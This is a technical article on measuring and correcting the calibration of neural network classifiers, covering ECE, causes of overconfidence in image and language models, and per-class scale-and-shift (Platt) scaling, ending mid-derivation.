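# Calibrating a trained neural network's confidence with a learned scale and shift for each class

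## What does it mean for a network's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat", "dog" or "fox". Neural network classifiers usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, which people naturally read as the chance that the answer is right. That reading is correct if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Many networks are not calibrated. A common fix is to leave the network unchanged and pass its scores through a small correcting function. One family of these functions has two learned numbers for each class, a scale that stretches or shrinks the class's score and a shift that raises or lowers it.

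Calibration matters most when a system has to hand over doubtful cases. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic network should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that physicians expect some form of confidence with any prediction, since blood tests already come with a confidence interval. Every such hand-over needs a cut-off, which depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give a rule for setting it in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the best policy is to raise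 the alarm only when the score is above 0.8. This rule assumes that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance. If events with that score happen only 60% of the time, the system will raise alarms when it shouldn't, and nobody can tell from the scores alone.

### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classification network outputs one real number for each class, called a logit and written z_k for class k. A larger logit favours its class more, but logits can be negative or far above 1, so they are not probabilities. A function then converts them to probabilities, and the choice of function depends on whether the classes are mutually exclusive.

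Where exactly one class is right, the usual choice is softmax, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total over all K classes:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

In other tasks several labels can apply to one input, or none. *EUFCC-340K* (2024), a dataset of images from museum and library collections, attaches many tags to a single object. Medical coding is a larger case: Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, worked with hospital notes and 8,930 possible codes. Networks for such tasks typically apply a separate sigmoid to each logit:

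p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

The same logits of 2, 1 and 0 now become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. They sum to more than 2, which is possible because each is the probability of a yes to a separate yes-or-no question.

Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, since the common factor cancels, but lowers the sigmoid scores to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Softmax scores are relative, so a picture that resembles none of the classes still gets probabilities that sum to 1, whereas sigmoid scores can be low for every class or high for several. *SIDE* (2025), a method for making image classifiers easier to explain, replaces softmax with sigmoids partly for this reason. With only two classes the distinction mostly disappears, because the softmax probability of the first class is the sigmoid of z_1 − z_2.

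Both functions guarantee numbers between 0 and 1. Neither guarantees that those numbers match any frequency in the world.

### The top answer, each class, the whole vector

A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking a confidence of 0.7 requires a group of answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten answers that all carry a confidence of 0.7. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten if seven are right. Meteorologists checked forecasts this way long before neural networks existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%. Those forecasts look slightly too low, but the gap amounts to about one rainy day and could easily be due to chance.

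With more than two classes, one has to decide which numbers to check. The weakest demand looks only at the answer the network gives. Among all inputs where the confidence is p, the answer should be right with frequency p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Per-class calibration asks more: the score of each class should match how often that class occurs, whether or not it is the network's answer. For every class k and every value s,

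P(true class is k | p_k = s) = s

*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of how much these two can differ. The version here extends it to three classes. A network sees 200 photographs and produces only two different sets of scores.

| Photographs | Scores for cat, dog, fox | Answer | True cats, dogs, foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | cat | 20, 40, 40 |
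| Other 100 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | dog | 0, 100, 0 |

Every answer has a confidence of 0.6, and 120 of the 200 answers (60%) are right, so the top answer is perfectly calibrated. Yet "cat" at 0.6 is right only 20% of the time, while "dog" at 0.6 is always right. Only the fox score matches how often its class occurs, since it is 0.2 for every picture and 40 of the 200 pictures are foxes. Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the problem with a patient who is told that they have a certain disease with probability 0.6. The patient wants to know how often people given *that* diagnosis at 0.6 really have the disease, but top-answer calibration gives only the average over all diagnoses.

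Real networks show the same pattern in milder form. Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched it almost exactly, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it answered with one class and about 90% when it answered with another. These percentages are rough because few photographs fell in that range; nearly 92% had a confidence above 0.9. The effect also appeared above 0.9, where the overall error was about 0.01 but the error for one class, which made up about 8% of the answers, was about 0.05.

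Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, found a similar split in another network on the same photographs. They had corrected the network with temperature scaling, which adjusts all classes by one shared number. A statistical test did not reject calibration of the top answer at the 1% level, though it would have at the 5% level (p = 0.017). The same test rejected per-class calibration (p < 0.0001). A correction with separate parameters for each class is meant to reduce this kind of error.

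In multi-label tasks, per-class calibration is the natural standard because each label is a separate decision. Henning and colleagues warn against checking all labels in one pool. Overconfidence on one label and underconfidence on another can cancel out, so a hospital coder may trust the score for a particular code because the system looks well calibrated on average.

The strictest notion concerns the whole vector of probabilities at once. Among all inputs that receive the vector q, each class should occur with the frequency that q gives it:

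P(true class is k | p = q) = q_k for every k

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated for its top answer and for every class without its whole probability vectors being calibrated. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) constructed a classifier with six possible outputs that passes both of the weaker tests and still gets every vector wrong. Where it outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and where it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0.0, 0.7, 0.3). The first class has a score of 0.1 in both cases and an average frequency of 0.1, so the errors cancel when that class is checked alone. Such errors can matter in practice. In their driving example, a car that assigns 0.9 to "nothing there" may need to act differently if the remaining 0.1 belongs to a person than if it belongs to an animal. Gupta and Ramdas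 consider whole-vector calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes, because almost no two inputs share the same vector, which leaves too little data for each one.

Per-class calibration is usually ranked as stronger than calibration of the top answer, and in practice it nearly always is, but it does not guarantee that the top answer is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues give a 40-case counterexample in which every class is calibrated, yet the answers at a confidence of 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. The names also vary between authors. "Confidence calibration" and "top-label calibration" often both mean calibration of the top answer, but Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label" for a stricter version that checks each predicted class separately. Whole-vector calibration is also called "full", "canonical", "joint" or "strong" calibration.

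### Drawing and measuring the gap

Confidence varies continuously, so answers rarely share exactly the same value, and they are usually grouped into bins, such as ten of equal width from 0 to 1. A reliability diagram then shows one point per bin, with the average confidence of its answers on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. If the network is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a histogram often accompanies it.

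The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the vertical distance from the diagonal in each bin and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With n answers in total and n_m of them in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a network gives 200 answers. It attaches 0.9 to 100 of them, of which 75 are right, and 0.6 to the other 100, of which 60 are right. The first bin has a gap of |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15 and the second a gap of |0.60 − 0.60| = 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so

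ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075

Confidence and accuracy differ by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the entire gap comes from overconfidence at high confidence levels. This result depends on the choice of bins, one of several known weaknesses of the measure.

Per-class ECE repeats the calculation for each class's scores and averages the results. For the 200 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes, the ordinary ECE is 0. The cat scores are off by 0.4 on the first hundred pictures and by 0.2 on the rest, an average of 0.3. The dog scores are also off by 0.3 on average and the fox scores by 0, so the per-class ECE is 0.2.

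Even a per-class ECE of zero does not make a classifier useful. Of those 200 photographs, 10% show cats, 70% dogs and 20% foxes. A program that ignores its input and outputs (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) every time is calibrated in every sense above, and it cannot tell a cat from a fox. For this reason researchers also report measures that reward telling classes apart. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

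log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i(true class of example i)

A probability of 0.9 for the true class costs 0.11, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and a probability of zero costs infinitely much. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, where y_ik is 1 if example i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

It runs from 0 to 2 in this form, though some authors halve it. Both measures are lowest on average when the scores equal the true probabilities, so a classifier cannot improve its expected result by giving higher or lower scores.

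On the photographs, the program with the constant output has a Brier score of 0.46. The network in the table has a worse score, 0.56, although its ordinary ECE is zero. Replacing its two score vectors with the true frequencies, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0), would lower its Brier score to 0.32. The 0.24 this removes is calibration error, and the remaining 0.32 is refinement error. The refinement error comes from the first hundred pictures, where cats, dogs and foxes all receive identical scores, so no function of those scores can distinguish them.

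### Correcting a network after training

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the log loss on the training examples is low. Post-hoc calibration starts after training. The network is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, and a second, much smaller function g is trained to turn its scores into better ones. For an input x, the network outputs f(x) and the user receives g(f(x)). Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena* that g needs only the network's predictions, so the approach works even for a model whose internals are inaccessible.

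The function g has to learn from labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set. A network does better on its training examples than on new ones, and sometimes gets nearly all of them right. If g learned from those examples, it would leave a confidence of 0.99 unchanged or raise it, because the network's accuracy on them would justify that confidence. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes the result as a biased calibrator, whose probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than they should be. The library can calibrate a frozen model, but the user has to make sure that the training and calibration sets do not overlap. A fair evaluation of the calibrated confidences needs a third set, the test set, because g also fits its own examples better than new ones.

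Guo and colleagues let the calibration set be the same held-out data that developers already use to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also assume that training, calibration and test examples all come from the same source. Calibration sets are usually small, because labelled examples set aside for calibration can't be used to train the network, and this limits how complex g can be. A scale and a shift for each class come to 20 numbers for ten classes and 2,000 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, a calibration set of 5,000 examples spread evenly would contain five examples of each class.

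## Why do large networks become overconfident, and do current ones still?

Many networks trained by minimising log loss are poorly calibrated, even though log loss favours true probabilities. Fitting a single extra number with the same loss often corrects most of the miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) call this an apparent paradox in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a study of temperature scaling. It happens because the extra number is fitted on examples the network did not train on, and near-certainty is justified only on the training examples.

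### How training inflates the logits

Take a network with two classes, and let the margin m be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class. The answer is right when m is positive, and the example's log loss is

log loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

With two classes, let the margin m be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The loss on an example falls as m grows but never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore lower its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than 1, which changes no answer. Suppose the margin is 2 on every training example. On new examples the two logits are also 2 apart, but 12% of the answers are wrong, and for those the margin is −2.

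| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Log loss on training examples (all right) | Log loss on new examples (88% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.96 |

With the original logits, the network is calibrated on new examples but underconfident on its training examples, all of which it gets right. Training removes that underconfidence by enlarging the logits. Once they are four times as large, the training loss is almost zero, but the loss on new examples has more than doubled because the loss on each wrong answer has risen from 2.1 to 8.0. The error rate on new examples stays at 12%.

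Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where this leads in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features, on data that some set of weights w* separates without error. Wherever the weights currently stand, adding a little of w* to them raises every margin and so lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite weights, and the length of the weight vector, its norm, grows without limit. After t steps the weights are

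w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is a fixed vector pointing in the direction that keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Ignoring the remainder, the norm after a million steps is only twice the norm after a thousand. The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t.

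The error rate can fall while the weights grow in length, because their direction is still improving. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Between epoch 50 and the end, the length (norm) of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Training error fell from 4% to zero and validation error from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. This matches the theory for linear classifiers, but the proof extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed.

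### Depth, width and weight decay

Experiments by Guo and colleagues in 2017 made overconfidence a standard concern. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. A wide ResNet in the same study had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

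They then varied one feature of a network at a time and measured the ECE.

- **Depth and width.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and added filters to a ResNet with 14 layers. The ECE grew substantially in both cases, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In a six-layer network it slightly improved accuracy and worsened calibration, at high and low learning rates alike.
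- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, so it works directly against the growth that Soudry and colleagues describe. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as the penalty rose well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Developers had been moving the other way: the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones, or less.

In one training run on CIFAR-100, a network's probabilities got worse while its accuracy improved. At epoch 250, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, to a tenth of its value, and test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Over the following epochs, test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, but log loss rose again because the network's probabilities were overfit to the training data.

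Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. Their caution was justified, because each comparison used one type of network on one dataset, and changing a network's depth also changes how completely and how quickly it fits its training set.

Later work supports their interpretation of training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the validation loss into calibration error and refinement error, and finds that the two reach their minimums at different times during training, so stopping when the total loss is lowest minimises neither. It recommends stopping when the refinement error is lowest, even if the network is overconfident at that point, and then removing the calibration error with a post-hoc correction.

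Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general rule in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. They observed that networks trained with log loss are usually close to calibrated on their own training examples, and that

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

This rule is a regularity in their experiments, not a theorem. Under it, a network with 20% test error and no training error could have a test ECE of up to 0.20, whereas one with 20% error on both sets should have almost none. To test the rule, they trained a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, to tell cars from trucks. When it trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images, it was well calibrated for roughly the first thousand steps, even while its test error was above 20%. It then began to fit the training images much better than new ones. Most of its confidences moved above 0.9, and its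 test ECE rose until it nearly equalled the test error. When the network instead trained on new images throughout, drawn from a synthetic collection of five million, its test ECE stayed at about 0.05 or less.

So a large network is at risk of overconfidence mainly when its training set is small enough to fit completely. However, the rule gives only an upper limit on ECE. If two networks both fit their training sets perfectly, the one with fewer test errors has the lower limit, but its ECE can still be higher if its logits have grown further. This may be why adding depth and width could lower the error but raise the ECE in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

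### Overconfidence in a small, correct model

A model does not have to be oversized to be overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Their subject is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of d features through a sigmoid. They assumed that the true labels come from exactly such a model, with normally distributed features, and that a statistician fits the weights to n examples by minimising log loss without any penalty. They let n and d grow together, with the ratio d/n fixed at a small value. Then for every p between 0.5 and 1,

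p − P(label is 1 | predicted probability = p) ≈ C_p · d/n, where C_p > 0

The model's predictions are too extreme at every level, even though it has the right form and far more examples than parameters. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 features, the overconfidence was visible across the whole reliability diagram. Doubling the number of examples would roughly halve the overconfidence.

Estimation error causes the overconfidence. With limited data, the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, so part of every fitted score is noise unrelated to the label. This noise has probably inflated a high fitted score, and the true score is closer to zero on average, much as a student's best exam result tends to overstate their ability. The spread of possible true scores lowers the probability a little more, because the sigmoid flattens as scores rise, so a true score above the average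 raises the probability less than one equally far below lowers it.

The theorem covers only fitting without a penalty on the weights. Its conclusion also depends on the number of features and the shape of the sigmoid. If the number of features stays fixed as the number of examples grows, as in classical statistics, the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. Bai and colleagues also constructed a function to replace the sigmoid for which the fitted model is underconfident at some confidence levels.

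Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) put the penalty back in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*. They analysed a similar problem, in which the fit minimises

log loss + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

The classifier is overconfident when λ is near zero and becomes underconfident as λ grows. A value in between makes a given confidence level about right, but tuning for accuracy may not find it. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ that minimises the error rate on held-out data with the λ that minimises the log loss on the same data. The two gave nearly the same test performance, but in most settings the λ chosen by log loss left the classifier much less overconfident, and with very little data it made the classifier slightly underconfident. With plentiful, noisy data, the λ chosen by error rate left the classifier less overconfident.

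Their analysis also covers data too scarce to constrain the weights. At one noise level, a training set with fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature is separable, so the weights grow indefinitely unless they are penalized. New examples given a probability of 0.75 then have the label 1 only half the time. Above that threshold, the overconfidence shrinks as data accumulates. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights and does not account for uncertainty about them. A Bayesian classifier, which averages its predictions over all the weights that the data leaves plausible, is calibrated at every confidence level in the same problem.

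Size is therefore one cause of overconfidence. A network with enough capacity can separate its training examples, and once it does, only penalties and the length of training limit how large its logits grow. Size does not explain why a small, correctly specified model is overconfident. It also does not determine whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, since a strong enough penalty produces underconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro add that in the theory of logistic regression, calibration does not get steadily worse as the number of parameters rises relative to the data.

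### Newer image networks

By 2021 the best image classifiers no longer showed the trend that Guo and colleagues had found. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 models from 16 families. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. These included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions.

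Within almost every family, larger models still had a somewhat higher calibration error and a lower error rate. But size did not explain the differences between families. At the same accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large ResNets, and making BiT larger or smaller did not close the gap.

More pretraining data did not close the calibration gap either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, one small version had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer pretraining made BiT more accurate but worse calibrated, as the account of growing logits would suggest. Minderer and colleagues speculated that the architecture itself plays an important part.

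Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found that all three were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of only 0.038. Across the six networks in the comparison, the more accurate ones tended to be worse calibrated, which is the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues had reported. But six networks is a small sample compared with Minderer and colleagues' 180, so the evidence that these three are underconfident is stronger than the evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

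Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they list several candidates: architecture, the scale and variety of pretraining data, heavier data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and stronger regularisation (weight decay and other methods of reducing overfitting). Regularisation is plausible because it can give the loss a minimum at finite logits. For example, label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, might set the training target for the right class to 0.9 instead of 1. With two classes, the loss is then lowest when the logits differ by about 2.2, and a larger margin increases it. A network that learns to output 0.9 and is right 97% of the time is underconfident. Testing whether this explains the calibration of ConvNeXt, EVA or BEiT would require controlled training runs, which Hekler and colleagues considered beyond the scope of their study.

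This kind of underconfidence is easy to correct with a single number. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, slightly below the older vision transformer's 0.021 after the same treatment. Most of ConvNeXt's error was therefore a general lack of confidence. Temperature scaling has to enlarge ConvNeXt's logits, whereas it had to shrink those of the 2017 networks.

The pattern did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, regardless of generation. A network's calibration on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to its calibration after it is retrained for another task.

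### Language models before and after fine-tuning

Large language models are softmax classifiers too. They assign a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D serve as confidences in the four answers. Developers first train a base model to predict a huge body of text, using log loss. Then they adapt it for use, often in several stages:

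- Supervised fine-tuning continues with log loss on examples of good responses.
- Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a reward, which may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, so that it favours the better one.

Base models are often well calibrated. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters, and more capable models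 were neither better nor worse calibrated. Many of the adapted models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are well calibrated because miscalibration would leave a simple way to reduce the log loss, which training should find. For example, if a model's answers with a confidence of 0.7 were right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of the favoured answer in all those cases would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help, but they assume that training finds such adjustments. This assumption is easier to accept for a base model than for an image network on its hundredth pass through 10,000 pictures, because the base model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times, as in the experiment with fresh images.

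The explanation also requires that the model can predict its likely answer in advance. It often cannot when it reasons step by step, and even base models were poorly calibrated in that case. On grade-school mathematics they became underconfident. The most common answer among the 50 responses was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of them.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of calibration directly in *BaseCal*. They asked adapted models trivia questions and used each answer's average token probability as its confidence. They then had the corresponding base model score the same answers.

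| Model | ECE with the adapted model's own probabilities | ECE with the base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.212 | 0.027 |

The answers are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities. But the base models were not reliable on every dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, base-model scoring lowered Llama3.1's ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246.

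The studies disagree about which stage of adaptation harms calibration. Tan and colleagues tested Olmo2 after each stage and found that every one impaired calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found clear miscalibration only after DPO. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to repair calibration. They further trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. The fine-tuning examples came from the same tasks as the test questions, which may be why the result was so much better than for Olmo2. Log loss fits a model's probabilities to its training data, which improves calibration in later use only as far as that data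 resembles what the model then encounters.

Rewards work differently. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Log loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If instead it earns one point for each right answer and outputs A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so even a slight advantage for A pushes its probability towards certainty. Xie and colleagues describe this effect.

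In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this effect while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same question. On competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the ECE that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, which made the problem moderately worse. Under such a reward, a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses does as well as one that puts it all on a single correct response. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the best policy puts all its probability on one response, but the reward gives no advantage to spreading it.

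Other causes may contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how adapted models assess their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are less confident in the same answer when the user supplies it. The same paper cites benchmark scoring as a cause, because most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

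Reinforcement learning can keep a model calibrated if it rewards accurate probabilities and the algorithm does not distort that reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to state the probability of chance events, rewarding them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. With this reward, two older algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models, while GRPO produced highly overconfident ones. The paper attributes the difference to the way GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which biases the updates.

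## What do a scale and a shift per class do to the scores?

The correction with a scale and a shift for each class grew out of a formula for two classes, Platt scaling. It multiplies a score s by a scale a, adds a shift b and applies the sigmoid, which gives the probability of a "yes":

p = sigmoid(a·s + b)

Platt (1999) introduced it in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. A support vector machine outputs a signed distance from the boundary between two classes. The sign gives the predicted class, but the distance is not a probability. Training a similar classifier directly on log loss would produce probabilities, but its predictions would depend on many more of the training examples. Platt instead trained the support vector machine as usual and learned a and b afterwards. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the method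 is called "scaling" because, strictly speaking, calibration starts from probabilities.

Mattei and Loureiro trace the older version, which has a scale and no shift, to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. If the best-fitting scale is above 1, the forecast probabilities vary too little, and if it is between 0 and 1, they vary too much. Medical researchers still use variants of this test.

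### The effect on a single score

The two numbers are easiest to follow in terms of odds, the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. A probability of 0.95 has odds of 19, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. This logarithm, the log-odds, undoes the sigmoid: sigmoid(2.94) = 0.95. Platt's formula makes the new log-odds equal to a·s + b. If s is the log-odds of the old probability, then

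new odds = exp(b) · (old odds)^a

A scale of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, which fall to 4.4, so the score becomes 0.81. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. Any scale between 0 and 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5, and a scale above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. A shift multiplies all the odds by the same factor. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.69, the odds double, so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.95 becomes 0.97.

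The new probability is one half when a·s + b = 0, or s = −b/a. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a yes is more likely than a no only when the score is above 2. With a scale of 0, the score would have no effect on the probability. A negative scale would reverse the order, which makes sense only if higher scores go with fewer true cases.

A scale of 1 and a shift of 0 leave the log-odds as they are, so Platt's formula can leave a calibrated classifier unchanged. It can't do this if s is a probability instead of a log-odds value. For example, with a = 5.49 and b = −2.75, the formula leaves probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 unchanged, but it turns 0.3 into 0.25 and 0.99 into 0.94. No choice of a and b leaves every probability unchanged. Silva Filho and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of Platt scaling, along with its failure to soften overconfident probabilities in their tests. Both problems come from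 using probabilities as the input. On log-odds, a scale below 1 corrects overconfident scores.

### Where the sigmoid comes from

The sigmoid may look like an arbitrary choice of curve, but it follows from a simple assumption about the scores. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work through the derivation. Suppose that the scores of the true yes cases follow a normal distribution with mean m_1, and those of the no cases a normal distribution with mean m_0. Let π_1 and π_0 be the shares of yes and no cases, and f_1(s) and f_0(s) the densities of the two distributions at the score s. Bayes' rule then gives

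P(yes | s) = π_1·f_1(s) / (π_1·f_1(s) + π_0·f_0(s)) = sigmoid( log(π_1/π_0) + log f_1(s) − log f_0(s) )

If both distributions have the same variance v, the logarithm of each density is a constant minus (s − m)²/(2v). Subtracting one from the other cancels the s² terms and leaves a straight line in s. The result is Platt's formula with

a = (m_1 − m_0) / v

b = log(π_1/π_0) − (m_1² − m_0²) / (2v)

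The scale is large when the two groups of scores lie far apart relative to their variance. If the means are 2 and −2, the variance is 4, and there are equally many yes and no cases, then a = 1 and b = 0, so the score is already the correct log-odds. If prolonged training then makes every score four times as large, the means become 8 and −8 and the variance becomes 64. The formula gives a = 16/64 = 0.25, which exactly undoes the increase.

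The shift depends on how common the class is. With the original scores but only 10% yes cases, b becomes log(1/9) = −2.2, and the score at which yes and no are equally likely moves from 0 to 2.2. A correction with a scale and no shift is right only if b is zero. With equally many yes and no cases, for example, the two means would have to be equally far from zero on opposite sides. Berta and colleagues see no reason to expect this in practice.

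The scores do not have to follow normal distributions. The derivation only needs the logarithm of the ratio f_1/f_0 to be a straight line in s. Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, shows that two exponential distributions, which are strongly lopsided, lead to the same formula. Kull and colleagues also point out that Platt scaling can be derived from normal distributions but does not assume them.

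With unequal variances, the s² terms no longer cancel. If the yes scores have standard deviation σ_1 and the no scores σ_0, then

P(yes | s) = sigmoid(c·s² + a·s + b)

c = 1/(2σ_0²) − 1/(2σ_1²)

a = m_1/σ_1² − m_0/σ_0²

b = log( π_1·σ_0 / (π_0·σ_1) ) + m_0²/(2σ_0²) − m_1²/(2σ_1²)

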